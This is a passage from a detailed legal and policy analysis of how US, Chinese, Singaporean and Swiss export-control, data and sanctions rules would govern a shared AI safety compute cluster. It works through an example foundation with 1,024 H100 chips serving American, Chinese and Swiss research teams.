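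Being an intergovernmental organisation might help the operator a little with buying chips. Such an organisation, headquartered in Geneva, has no parent company, so Chinese membership should not in itself make it count as a buyer headquartered in a restricted country, although BIS does not appear to have addressed the point. If the United States joined, it could promise in the founding treaty to license the cluster's chips. That promise would protect the supply better than any immunity the host could grant, but it would depend on the American government wanting the cluster to exist.

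## Chinese law on labs that use a foreign cluster

Under Chinese law, a Chinese laboratory that uploads a model, code or data to a cluster in Zurich may be exporting it. The laboratory bears most of the legal risk, because its staff and money are in China. The cluster's operator is exposed mainly if it limits or refuses Chinese users in order to obey US law.

### The Export Control Law

China controls sensitive exports through two systems. The Export Control Law covers dual-use, military and nuclear items. A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

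China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers transfers out of China and also the supply of a controlled item by a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreigner (China Justice Observer, *Export Control Law of China*, 2020). On that wording, a Chinese engineer who gives a controlled design to a Swiss colleague in Zurich may need a Chinese licence. The dual-use regulation in force since December 2024 also covers transfers through donation, cooperation and assistance (*Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2026), so an unpaid academic exchange can be an export.

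The list of dual-use items does not appear to name general-purpose AI models, but the law also covers unlisted items that the exporter knows, or should know, may endanger China's "national security or interest". This catch-all is much wider than the Swiss and Singaporean ones, which concern weapons of mass destruction. A laboratory that is unsure can ask the commerce ministry. The ministry must normally decide a licence application within 45 working days, excluding time for expert opinions or site visits. The fine for exporting without a required licence can be 5 to 10 times the turnover involved. If there was little or no turnover, as in most research, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or roughly $70,000 to $740,000.

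### The technology catalogue

The catalogue matters more for AI. The regulations behind it define technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation (Lexis China, *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import*, 2020). For restricted technology, the exporter needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it negotiates and a permit before it transfers anything (Taipei Times, 2020). A laboratory that agrees terms with the operator before asking for permission may therefore have broken the rules.

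Since 2020, China's technology export catalogue has listed some speech technology, interactive AI interfaces and personalised recommendation based on data analysis as restricted. Few safety projects would need to export any of these.

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, gives many of the thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, explains what the ministries wanted to cover. The entries most relevant to a safety cluster are:

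| Technology in the draft | Proposed treatment | Safety work it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | Any test of the model on a foreign cluster |
| Models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Testing a specialised model, however small |
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten | Restricted | Evaluating closed frontier models |
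| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Red-teaming for cyberattacks |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Measuring a model's hacking skills |
| Agents above set performance levels | Restricted, or prohibited if mainly for defence, core government or critical infrastructure | Testing unreleased agents |
| High-speed links between the chips or servers of large clusters | Restricted | Chinese help in building the cluster |

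The draft uses the same 10²⁶ figure as the US control on model weights that BIS withdrew in November. The top-ten test is less predictable because a model can enter or leave the ranking when a competitor releases a new one.

The agent entry could cover ordinary research tools. According to Rong, one of the entry's tests covers planning technology that breaks a task into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the steps. Another covers the use of at least 200 outside tools. A Shanghai team that wants to study how its own unpublished agent misbehaves may need a licence for the software around the model as well as for the model.

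The ministries exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but anyone can run it in Zurich because its developer has published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is closed, so Baidu would probably need a licence to bring it to the cluster. The exclusion also gives a team that builds cyber tests a reason to publish the parts that are safe to release.

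### Uploading a model under the draft

In answers to reporters, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said it mainly considers whether restricted technology moves out of China. Deploying a restricted model on machines abroad is an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, app or website is not. A Zurich team would therefore need no Chinese technology licence to send test prompts to a model that stays in Beijing. Neither side would learn much about the weights that way, however, and the cluster's chips would do little of the computing.

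The ministry says it would grant automatic licences for some exports almost as soon as the exporter files. These include deployment in lower-risk settings such as the company's own cloud abroad, joint research and development using foreign resources, and participation in international standards work. A neutral cluster isn't the laboratory's own cloud, but work done there could qualify as joint research. A Beijing team and a Boston team studying the same model would fit that category well. An evaluation in which a foreign operator tests a Chinese model and returns a score fits less well, because the Chinese side may do no research. The parties could improve their case by designing the test together.

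The comment period on the draft list ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final version. Until they do, exporters must register before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports that had already started. They must name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use. The ministry requires registration when an exporter transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and it can add other cases.

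An upload for the laboratory's own experiment does not clearly match any of these. It looks more like licensing if the contract lets foreign researchers run or modify the model. Registering anyway seems sensible because, according to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then released models and licensed them abroad.

If a Chinese laboratory trains a model from scratch in Zurich, the weights are created abroad and so never leave China, but any unpublished training code that the team sends from Beijing does leave the country.

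### Sending data abroad

Two laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, govern most datasets. The Data Security Law gives the strictest protection to "core data", which concerns national security and major economic and social interests, and the next level to "important data". A laboratory must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before sending any amount of important data abroad. Since March 2024, it has had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have notified it or publicly designated the data as important. Data from academic cooperation is exempt from the assessment if it contains neither personal information nor important data. This exemption covers most code, benchmarks and measurements.

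The Personal Information Protection Law applies to chat logs and other records about people. Ordinary laboratories need:

- no filing to send non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year
- a standard contract or certification for 100,000 to 1 million people, or for sensitive information about fewer than 10,000
- a security assessment above those amounts

Chinese law treats health, financial and biometric records as sensitive, so a Shanghai laboratory needs an assessment to share conversations in which 10,000 Chinese users discuss their illnesses. The US rule on bulk data restricts an American partner that offers similar logs about Americans. It may be easiest for each side to analyse its own logs at home and exchange totals.

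Even below the limits, the laboratory must tell people that their data is going abroad, and if it relies on their consent, it usually needs separate consent for the transfer. Giving a foreign colleague remote access to a server in Beijing also counts as sending the data abroad. Serious violations carry a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

### Travel, investment and the Manus case

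No published rule appears to bar Chinese researchers from renting computing power abroad, but some may face less visible limits on travel. American newspapers reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Remote access to a cluster suits researchers in that position, so the operator should not require participants to come to Zurich.

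Investment rules matter if a Chinese institution wants a stake in the cluster. New State Council regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, and Rong describes them as controlling where AI companies move their people and shares. A Beijing university that pays a fifth of the costs in return for board seats may need approval at home before it signs.

The Chinese authorities have blocked the sale of an AI company even after it moved abroad. Manus, which develops AI agents, built its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese ministries began to investigate within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

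By then Meta had begun to integrate the company. It cut operational and data-sharing ties in June (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete user data generated after 29 December 2025 (China Money Network, 2026, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the reversal a "rare unwinding" of a cross-border technology deal.

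Beijing used investment law in this case, and renting time on a cluster is not an acquisition. But the case shows that moving a Chinese company to Singapore does not put its technology beyond Beijing's reach, at least while its founders have ties to China. Press reports in March 2026 said that two of the founders could not leave the country during the review. Having a neutral foundation take over a Chinese laboratory's spin-off, its code and its staff would carry a similar risk. Ordinary user accounts are much safer because they do not change ownership.

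### What a Chinese user may tell Washington

Chinese law limits how far a Chinese laboratory can help the operator meet the conditions of a US licence. The dual-use regulation requires Chinese citizens and organisations to report any foreign government request for a visit or on-site inspection related to export controls, and bars them from agreeing without the commerce ministry's consent. If BIS wanted to visit a Shanghai laboratory to check its use of the cluster, the laboratory would have to report the request and get that consent first. Breaches carry a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 3 million in serious cases.

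The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law also forbid giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. BIS has its own enforcement agents and may count as such a body, so a laboratory that sent it staff records would risk breaking these laws. Sending the records through the operator might not be much safer.

The operator's own logs are different because the cluster creates them in Zurich. An operator could therefore promise to give BIS the logs and the register of accounts without promising anything that only the Chinese laboratory holds. Swiss limits on handing business secrets to foreign authorities would still apply.

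### Claims by users whom the operator turns away

Suppose the operator cuts a Beijing university from 900 H100s to 300 because the operator has no US licence to provide more. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. A Chinese organisation harmed by a breach can sue in a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop the conduct.

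The law also lets the government put people and organisations that take part in such measures on a countermeasures list. The government can then refuse them visas, freeze their assets in China and ban Chinese organisations from dealing with them. State Council rules of March 2025 let officials summon an organisation that implements foreign measures and order it to change its conduct. The rules also specify further countermeasures, including bans on scientific cooperation and on providing the target with data.

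The commerce ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 cover cases in which foreign law unjustifiably stops Chinese citizens and companies from doing normal business with a third country. A US rule that limits what a Swiss foundation can rent to a Beijing university fits that description closely. The university should report the restriction to the ministry within 30 days, and the ministry can then issue an order forbidding compliance with the US rule. The rules let a Chinese party sue over losses caused by someone's compliance only if the ministry has issued such an order. The ministry published no order in the rules' first four years, and it does not appear to have issued one about chips or computing power.

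It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would treat the remote access rule as a discriminatory measure, though Chinese officials would probably call it one. When BIS warned companies in May 2025 about using Huawei's Ascend chips, the commerce ministry replied that anyone who implemented or helped implement the US measures might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry responded to the November 2026 rule by threatening countermeasures, but did not give companies a similar warning.

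### How realistic the risk is

Chinese authorities have used these powers, though mostly in larger disputes:

- **A private lawsuit.** A Chinese offshore engineering company sued a foreign customer that had withheld payment because of US sanctions. The Nanjing Maritime Court handled the case, and the customer paid under a settlement.
- **A trade blacklist.** In February 2025 the commerce ministry put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its unreliable entity list after investigating its treatment of cotton from Xinjiang, which US law largely keeps out of the American market.
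- **Export control listings.** The ministry barred exports of dual-use items to 10 US entities in June 2026 (Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). In July it listed 14 EU entities in response to an EU decision against Chinese ones, as CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* explains.

No published case appears to concern an operator that limited computing power. China also does not appear to have acted against Anthropic for barring Chinese-owned companies from its models in 2025, a much broader refusal than a cap on one university's chips.

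An operator with no assets in China has little to lose from a freeze or a fine there, but courts elsewhere may enforce a Chinese judgment. Singapore's courts have enforced Chinese money judgments, though they can refuse on public policy grounds. Swiss courts would normally not enforce one against a Swiss defendant that had not accepted the Chinese court's jurisdiction. The user agreement should therefore send disputes to courts or arbitration in Switzerland or Singapore. Staff who travel to China are also at risk, because a Chinese court can stop a foreigner from leaving the country while a civil case is open. The foundation's director might have to give up visits to partners in Beijing.

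A ban on Chinese institutions working with a safety cluster is the countermeasure that could seriously damage it. Chinese universities would obey, so Beijing would not need to enforce anything in Zurich, and the cluster would lose half of its purpose. The ministry seems unlikely to decide that a research facility warrants a ban while Chinese scientists benefit from the cluster.

The operator can lower the risk by promising each user only the computing power it can lawfully provide. A university that accepted a cap at the start has a weaker claim than one that loses half its chips mid-experiment. The contract should also let the operator suspend service when any law that applies to it requires this, and oblige it to apply for a licence before it reduces anyone's share. The application would show Chinese officials that the operator tried to keep the user.

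### China's reaction to the November rule and its policy on cooperation

China objected the day after BIS announced the rule. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in normal scientific and technological cooperation between China and other countries (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). The commerce ministry called for consultation and said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. The warning came days before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). By early December, China did not appear to have announced any countermeasure aimed specifically at the rule.

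China's AI safety policy is more open to joint work. When the commerce ministry published the draft catalogue, it said it supported dialogue and cooperation with all countries, on the basis of mutual respect and equality, to deal with the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. It also cited keeping AI under human control as one reason for the new restrictions. The operator of a safety cluster could quote both statements when a Chinese partner applies for a licence.

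On computing power, China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more infrastructure, common standards and help for developing countries. In August 2025, China also signed a statement on AI cooperation with other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic bloc (HSF Kramer). Neither document commits China to sharing machines with American researchers.

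The most concrete offer concerns the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The commerce ministry promises easier technology exports among the organisation's members for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The ministry does not mention safety research, but a member government hosting a cluster could argue that a shared testing facility serves all three purposes. Membership might also make American officials more suspicious of the host, which would be a serious problem for a cluster that depends on American chips.

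## One cluster taken through every test

Suppose a non-profit foundation in Singapore plans to buy 1,024 H100 chips, in 128 servers, for research on AI safety. Five institutions ask for accounts: the safety team of an American AI laboratory, the safety team of a Chinese AI company, a Chinese university, a Chinese research institute on the Entity List, and a Swiss university that employs several Chinese nationals. The Chinese company and the Chinese university are on no US list and have no listed owners. The foundation has no parent, and Chinese institutions pay it only ordinary user fees. One of its engineers is American and the others are Singaporean.

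An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cluster totals about 16.2 million. That is above the 12 million TPP that a data centre can provide to restricted-headquarters users without a licence. The foundation therefore sets aside 32 servers, or 256 chips, for the three Chinese institutions and every project they share with others. Those chips total about 4 million TPP, or about a third of the limit. The American laboratory and the Swiss university do their other work on the remaining 768 chips.

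### Delivering the chips

The foundation's supplier needs a US licence before it can ship the servers, because Singapore is one of the five countries BIS added to its destination control in November 2026 and the exclusion for American recipients does not cover the foundation. The foundation's ownership does not trigger a further licence requirement. Nor does remote access, as long as the supplier has good reason to believe that the Chinese users will stay within their 256 chips. The foundation should therefore send its charter, user list and scheduler settings with the order. At $300,000 a server, the order is worth about $38 million, and the maximum civil penalty for an unlicensed delivery would be twice that.

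Because BIS has to approve the delivery, it can also set terms for the users. Its conditions for chip sales to China include a list of remote users and limits on who may receive trained weights. If BIS applied them here, the Chinese university might need permission to take home a model that no export rule would otherwise block. BIS could also insist that the foundation exclude the listed institute.

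Finding a seller may be harder than getting the licence, given the reported halt to Nvidia server shipments in the region. Nanos and colleagues write that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, so the foundation may find used H100s at a good price. It would still need a licence to buy them inside Singapore.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that non-American cloud providers that rent out its data centre chips must prove where the chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. A non-profit that charges user fees may count as such a provider. The check could help satisfy BIS that the servers have not moved, but the Chinese teams will probably ask what else Nvidia can see.

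### Who may log in

**The American laboratory is allowed to use the cluster.** Its headquarters are in the United States, so its computing power does not count towards the limit. Its staff need to keep joint work with the Chinese company on the reserved servers, because work for that company on the other chips could also count towards the limit.

**The Chinese company is allowed within the cap.** It counts as a restricted-headquarters user, but the three Chinese institutions together have only 4 million TPP. The foundation should check the company's shareholders again before 10 January 2027, when the Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed organisations, is due to return.

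**Access for the Chinese university is allowed within the cap.** The same reasoning applies, and the result is the same whether BIS counts the three institutions separately or together. The foundation should still ask which department will use the account and who funds the project.

It is unclear whether the listed institute can lawfully use the cluster. It can probably log in and run its own code, but BIS does not appear to have confirmed this for AI chips. On a cluster built for joint work, it would also be hard to avoid sharing manuals or unpublished American code that the institute needs a licence to receive. The foundation would do better to open the cluster without the institute and ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

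**The Swiss university is allowed.** The rule for computing power depends on where the institution is headquartered, so having Chinese employees does not change the result. The foundation should ask whether any of them also works for an employer in China, because work for that employer belongs on the reserved servers. Their nationality still matters if anyone wants to show them controlled technology.

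The foundation could give its Chinese users much more compute. Ninety-four servers hold 752 H100s, or about 11.9 million TPP, which is just under the limit. Going that far would be unwise, because a takeover could suddenly turn an existing customer into a restricted-headquarters user. Eighty servers would total about 10.1 million TPP and leave some margin for such a change.

The legal consequences would be uncertain if a software fault let a joint job spread across all 1,024 chips for an hour. The supplier would not have known of this when it shipped the servers, and the foundation would not have intended it. Logs showing a quick correction would be the best defence, although BIS has not yet had time to explain how it treats accidents.

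### Replacing the chips or adding a site

The limit counts processing speed, so the Chinese users' share has to contain fewer machines each time Nvidia releases a faster chip.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips within the limit | Complete servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 757 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| B200 in a standard server | 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
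| B200 in a liquid-cooled rack | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
| B300 in a liquid-cooled rack | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks of 72 |
| Rubin, Nvidia's next generation | 133,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 90 | None or 1 rack of 72 |

The rack figures are based on 72 Blackwell chips per rack, the number in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. A fifth rack of B200s would bring the total to 14.4 million TPP. The control applies only above 12 million TPP, so 300 chips at 40,000 TPP each would still be lawful, and the 301st would need a licence.

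The B300 has a high TPP because BIS multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes and uses the highest result. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the B300 performs three times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore one and a half times as high when calculated at 4 bits as at 8.

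The result for the Rubin range depends on the same point. Nvidia has announced 1.2 exaflops (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) per rack with 8-bit numbers, which is 9.6 million TPP, and 3.6 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, which is 14.4 million TPP. At the 4-bit figure, a single rack could need a licence. BIS ignores speed that depends on the data containing many zeros, so an operator would have to ask Nvidia how much of the 4-bit figure counts.

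If the foundation replaced its 256 reserved H100s with the same number of B300s, the Chinese users' share would rise from 4 million to about 15.4 million TPP. A charter that allowed them "256 chips" would no longer protect anyone, so it should state the cap in TPP.

H200s may suit the foundation better than newer chips. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and interpretability teams often lack memory. According to IFP, most developers were not yet training with 4-bit numbers in December 2025. A safety team with B300s might therefore use up its allowance on speed that its software cannot exploit.

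A linked second site would not give the foundation a second allowance. If a partner in Zurich offered the Chinese users another 512 H100s through the same queue, the two sites together would provide 768 chips, 11 over the limit. BIS sensibly adds linked sites together, because otherwise a company could spread 10,000 H100s over 14 buildings, connect them with fast links and train one large model on all of them. Each building would be below the limit, but the network would have more than 13 times the limit.

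### What the American engineer may do

The engineer may help the American laboratory and the Swiss university with their experiments. Helping the Chinese company and the Chinese university is also lawful unless the engineer knows of a link to weapons programmes or military intelligence, so the foundation should record what each training run is for before the engineer works on it.

The listed institute is a harder case. An Entity List notice does not in itself stop an American from answering a question about a crashed job. But BIS often lists organizations for supporting the Chinese military, so the engineer cannot easily claim ignorance. If the published reason has nothing to do with military intelligence, § 744.6 probably doesn't prohibit the help. If the foundation admits the institute, it would be safer for a Singaporean colleague to support it.

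### Weights that come in and go out

The American laboratory wants the others to test a closed model with a trillion weights. It probably needs no licence to send the file to Singapore, since closed weights are now likely to be EAR99. If the model is its newest, the laboratory would be wise to ask BIS first, given what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Two reserved servers can run the model, but the laboratory must make sure the listed institute cannot open the file, since access could amount to an unlicensed transfer.

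The Chinese company can also offer a closed model. US law does not normally cover a model the company trained itself, as long as the American laboratory tests it in Singapore and makes no copy in the United States.

Going out, the answers depend on whose work is inside the file:

- A small model that the Chinese university trains from scratch can go home with it, unless the chip licence has a condition on weights.
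- A published model that the Chinese company fine-tunes can also leave, if the model's own licence allows the changes and the file contains no unpublished American technology.
- A fine-tuned copy of the American laboratory's closed model stays on the cluster, because the laboratory's contract will forbid its removal, though the laboratory might let the Chinese university take an adapter.
- The listed institute can probably download a model it trained from its own code and data. It could not receive anything built on the American laboratory's closed weights without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.
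- The Swiss university can take its own models to Zurich and let its Chinese employees work on them, as long as they are ordinary EAR99 models.

### What Singaporean and Chinese law add

Singapore requires no permit for any of the five to log in, and its catch-all control would stop a download only if weapons of mass destruction or missiles to deliver them were involved. The foundation's main duty there is to be truthful with its supplier, so it has to disclose in its end-user statement that three Chinese institutions will use the machines remotely.

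Chinese law could delay the Chinese company. The draft technology catalogue of October 2026 would require it to apply for a licence before uploading a closed model that meets the draft's thresholds for size, training computation or ranking. Until the ministries adopt the final list, the company should consider registering the transfer. The Chinese university, which plans to retrain open models and use public benchmarks, probably has nothing to file unless it also uses chat logs or other personal data.

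The foundation could face a claim under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law if it turns away the institute for being on an American list. Asking BIS for an opinion first would at least give the foundation something to show the institute.

### Would the limit hold back safety research?

Most academic clusters would be below the limit even if every chip went to Chinese users. The table compares some research machines, using sizes their owners have published, with xAI's commercial cluster Colossus as of June 2025. The Colossus chip counts come from IFP.

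| Cluster | Chips | Approximate TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, United States | 256 A100 | 1.3 million | 11% |
| Marlowe, Stanford University | 248 H100 | 3.9 million | 33% |
| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore's national supercomputing centre | 320 H100 | 5.1 million | 42% |
| Center for Generative AI, University of Texas at Austin | 600 H100 | 9.5 million | 79% |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 GH200 | 86 million | 7 times |
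| Alps, Lugano | 10,752 GH200 | 170 million | 14 times |
| Colossus, Memphis | 150,000 H100, 50,000 H200, 30,000 GB200 | 4.4 billion | 360 times |

The Center for AI Safety's cluster is the closest match in purpose because it gives free computing time to safety researchers at many institutions. The example's 256 H100s have about three times as much processing power. National machines such as Alps are far above the limit as a whole, but their operators could still give Chinese institutions a fixed share. On Alps, which belongs to the Swiss centre behind ICAIN, that share could be about 7 per cent of the chips.

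Published safety studies suggest that a share of this size would be enough for most work. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a single chip for under $200. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether removing dangerous biology from the training data makes a model safer. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so training one of these models on about half a trillion tokens takes some 2 × 10²² operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 256 reserved chips would finish in two or three days.

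Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is among the largest published interpretability projects. The team trained hundreds of small networks that break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. It reported using over 20 per cent of the computation that trained GPT-3. That is about 6 × 10²² operations, which the reserved chips could perform in about a week.

Memory would often run out first. Retraining every weight of a trillion-weight model takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must also store the pending changes and running averages. That is 16 terabytes, and 256 H100s have about 20, so one such experiment would fill most of the reserved servers and leave the other Chinese teams waiting. With H200s, the same servers would have 36 terabytes and the same TPP.

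The limit would constrain two kinds of work. The first is research that needs a new model close to the frontier, since a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the 256 reserved chips about 31 years. The second is verification, because a device that records traffic in a large data centre needs testing at roughly full scale, and 757 chips cannot reproduce the network of a 100,000-chip cluster.

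These studies are a few years old and come mostly from academics or open releases. Leading laboratories run safety experiments on their newest models and seldom publish how much compute these experiments use, so their needs may be much larger. Still, an operator whose Chinese users mainly evaluate, interpret and fine-tune existing models should be able to stay below the limit for some time.

### The same cluster in Zurich

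If the foundation were in Zurich with the same 256-chip cap, its supplier would not need a US licence to deliver the H100s. BIS therefore could not use a licence to impose conditions on users or weights, though the supplier would still want to see the cap and the user list.

The five login answers stay the same because BIS applies the remote access control and the Entity List worldwide. The answers for the American engineer also stay the same. Swiss law would let the teams download ordinary models, but the foundation would need the Swiss government's consent before BIS officers could inspect the servers.

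Zurich looks better for the purchase, although it could lose that advantage if BIS added Switzerland to its list. The change should affect new deliveries and transfers, not servers already in use by the same operator for the same purpose. A Zurich foundation that expected to grow would then be in the same position as one in Singapore.

### A cluster that only answers queries

Now suppose the Singapore foundation hosts the models and gives nobody direct access to the chips, so the five teams only send prompts and read the answers. Its supplier still needs the licence to deliver the chips. The computing power used to produce the answers probably also counts towards the limit, since BIS covers indirect access, but the foundation can measure it easily. A copy of a trillion-weight model takes about 250,000 TPP, so eight copies for the Chinese teams would take 2 million TPP, and the foundation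 could run 47 copies before it reached the limit.

If eight copies each produced 2,000 tokens per second, which is a rough assumption, together they could answer 10,000 test questions of 1,000 tokens each in about ten minutes.

The American laboratory would be more willing to offer its model, because nobody else could open the file. It would still have to guard against distillation and consider that the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The Chinese company could leave its own model in Shanghai and connect it through an API, which China's commerce ministry does not regard as exporting the technology.

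Letting the listed institute query an openly published model looks considerably safer than giving it an account on the machines, because it would receive only text, from weights that anyone can download. The legal position on queries to the American laboratory's closed model remains unclear, and the laboratory would be sensible to refuse them. Interpretability teams would lose the most under query-only access.

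### The answers for each user

The answers for Singapore assume that BIS has granted the delivery licence and attached no stricter conditions.

| Step or user | Singapore | Zurich | Queries only, Singapore | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of 1,024 H100s | Licence needed | Allowed | Licence needed | BIS controls deliveries to Singapore by destination, but not those to Switzerland. |
| American laboratory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Its own work does not count towards the limit. |
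| Chinese company | Allowed within the cap | Allowed within the cap | Open models allowed; closed American models unclear | All Chinese users together stay far below 12,000,000 TPP, but officials may object to access to a closed model. |
| Chinese university | Allowed within the cap | Allowed within the cap | Open models allowed; closed American models unclear | It is on no list, and the project has no known military-intelligence use. |
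| Listed institute, logging in or sending queries | Unclear | Unclear | Open models probably allowed; closed American models unclear | Remote access is probably a service, but BIS has not confirmed this for listed users of AI chips. |
| Listed institute, receiving unpublished American files | Refused | Refused | Refused | It needs a licence for them, and BIS usually presumes denial. |
| Swiss university with Chinese employees | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | BIS looks at the university's headquarters, not its employees' nationality. |
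| American engineer helping unlisted Chinese users | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The engineer needs a licence only with knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence link. |
| American engineer helping the listed institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The reason for the listing may point to a prohibited use. |
| Chinese users given all 1,024 chips | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | They would have 16.2 million TPP, and BIS would review the application case by case. |

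## How the rules may change, and the legal routes for joint safety work

An operator that opens a safety cluster in 2027 will probably want to run it for about five years. The United States has changed its rules on advanced chips at least five times since October 2022. Most pending changes would give officials more control over who logs in, and a few proposals in Congress would punish or forbid joint research with China.

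### The life of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

BIS tried to act sooner. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that a final rule reached the White House for review on 26 February 2026. BIS withdrew it about two weeks later. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS then planned to remove the old rule by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. It missed that date by seven weeks.

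Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. Agencies have to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce argued that its press release only opened a process and described how it would use its enforcement staff. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), because a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation changes policy for everyone it covers. Commerce should therefore have first sent Congress the announcement, which exporters had relied on for a year to ignore a regulation that was still binding.

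Suppose a foundation in Singapore opened a cluster in late 2022 with a five-year plan. It adds H100s every year and rents 1,000 of them to a university in Beijing.

| Period | Buying more H100s | Renting 1,000 H100s to the university |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No licence | No licence |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | No licence, because the foundation has no restricted headquarters or parent | No licence |
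| May 2025 to November 2026 | A worldwide licence requirement that BIS said it would not enforce | No licence, unless someone knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed by 17 February 2027 to continue |

A foundation in Zurich would again need no destination licence, after 18 months in which the regulations formally required one. BIS made all these changes without a vote in Congress, and it released the November 2026 rule only four days before it took effect.

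A licence gives some protection against sudden rule changes, but BIS licences normally last four years, and BIS can suspend or revoke them earlier. A cluster that opens in 2027 would still be operating when its first licence expired, and a new president would take office in January 2029.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would not prohibit anything by itself. BIS would still have to write regulations and keep two congressional committees informed, but it would not need their approval.

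The text printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person reaching an item under US jurisdiction through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. With that power, BIS could do several things that it cannot clearly do now:

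- **Regulate a service that is already running.** Under the November rule, BIS only threatens future export restrictions for data centres that were already over the limit. Under the bill, it could make it a violation to continue the service without a licence.
- **Decide whether an organisation on the Entity List may log in.** BIS could require a licence for any remote access by a listed institute, even to one chip.
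- **Control access to hosted software and models.** Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reads the bill as covering software that runs on a provider's servers. A Beijing team might then need a licence to send prompts to a closed American model in Zurich.
- **Ban someone from remote access as a penalty**, as it can now ban them from exporting.

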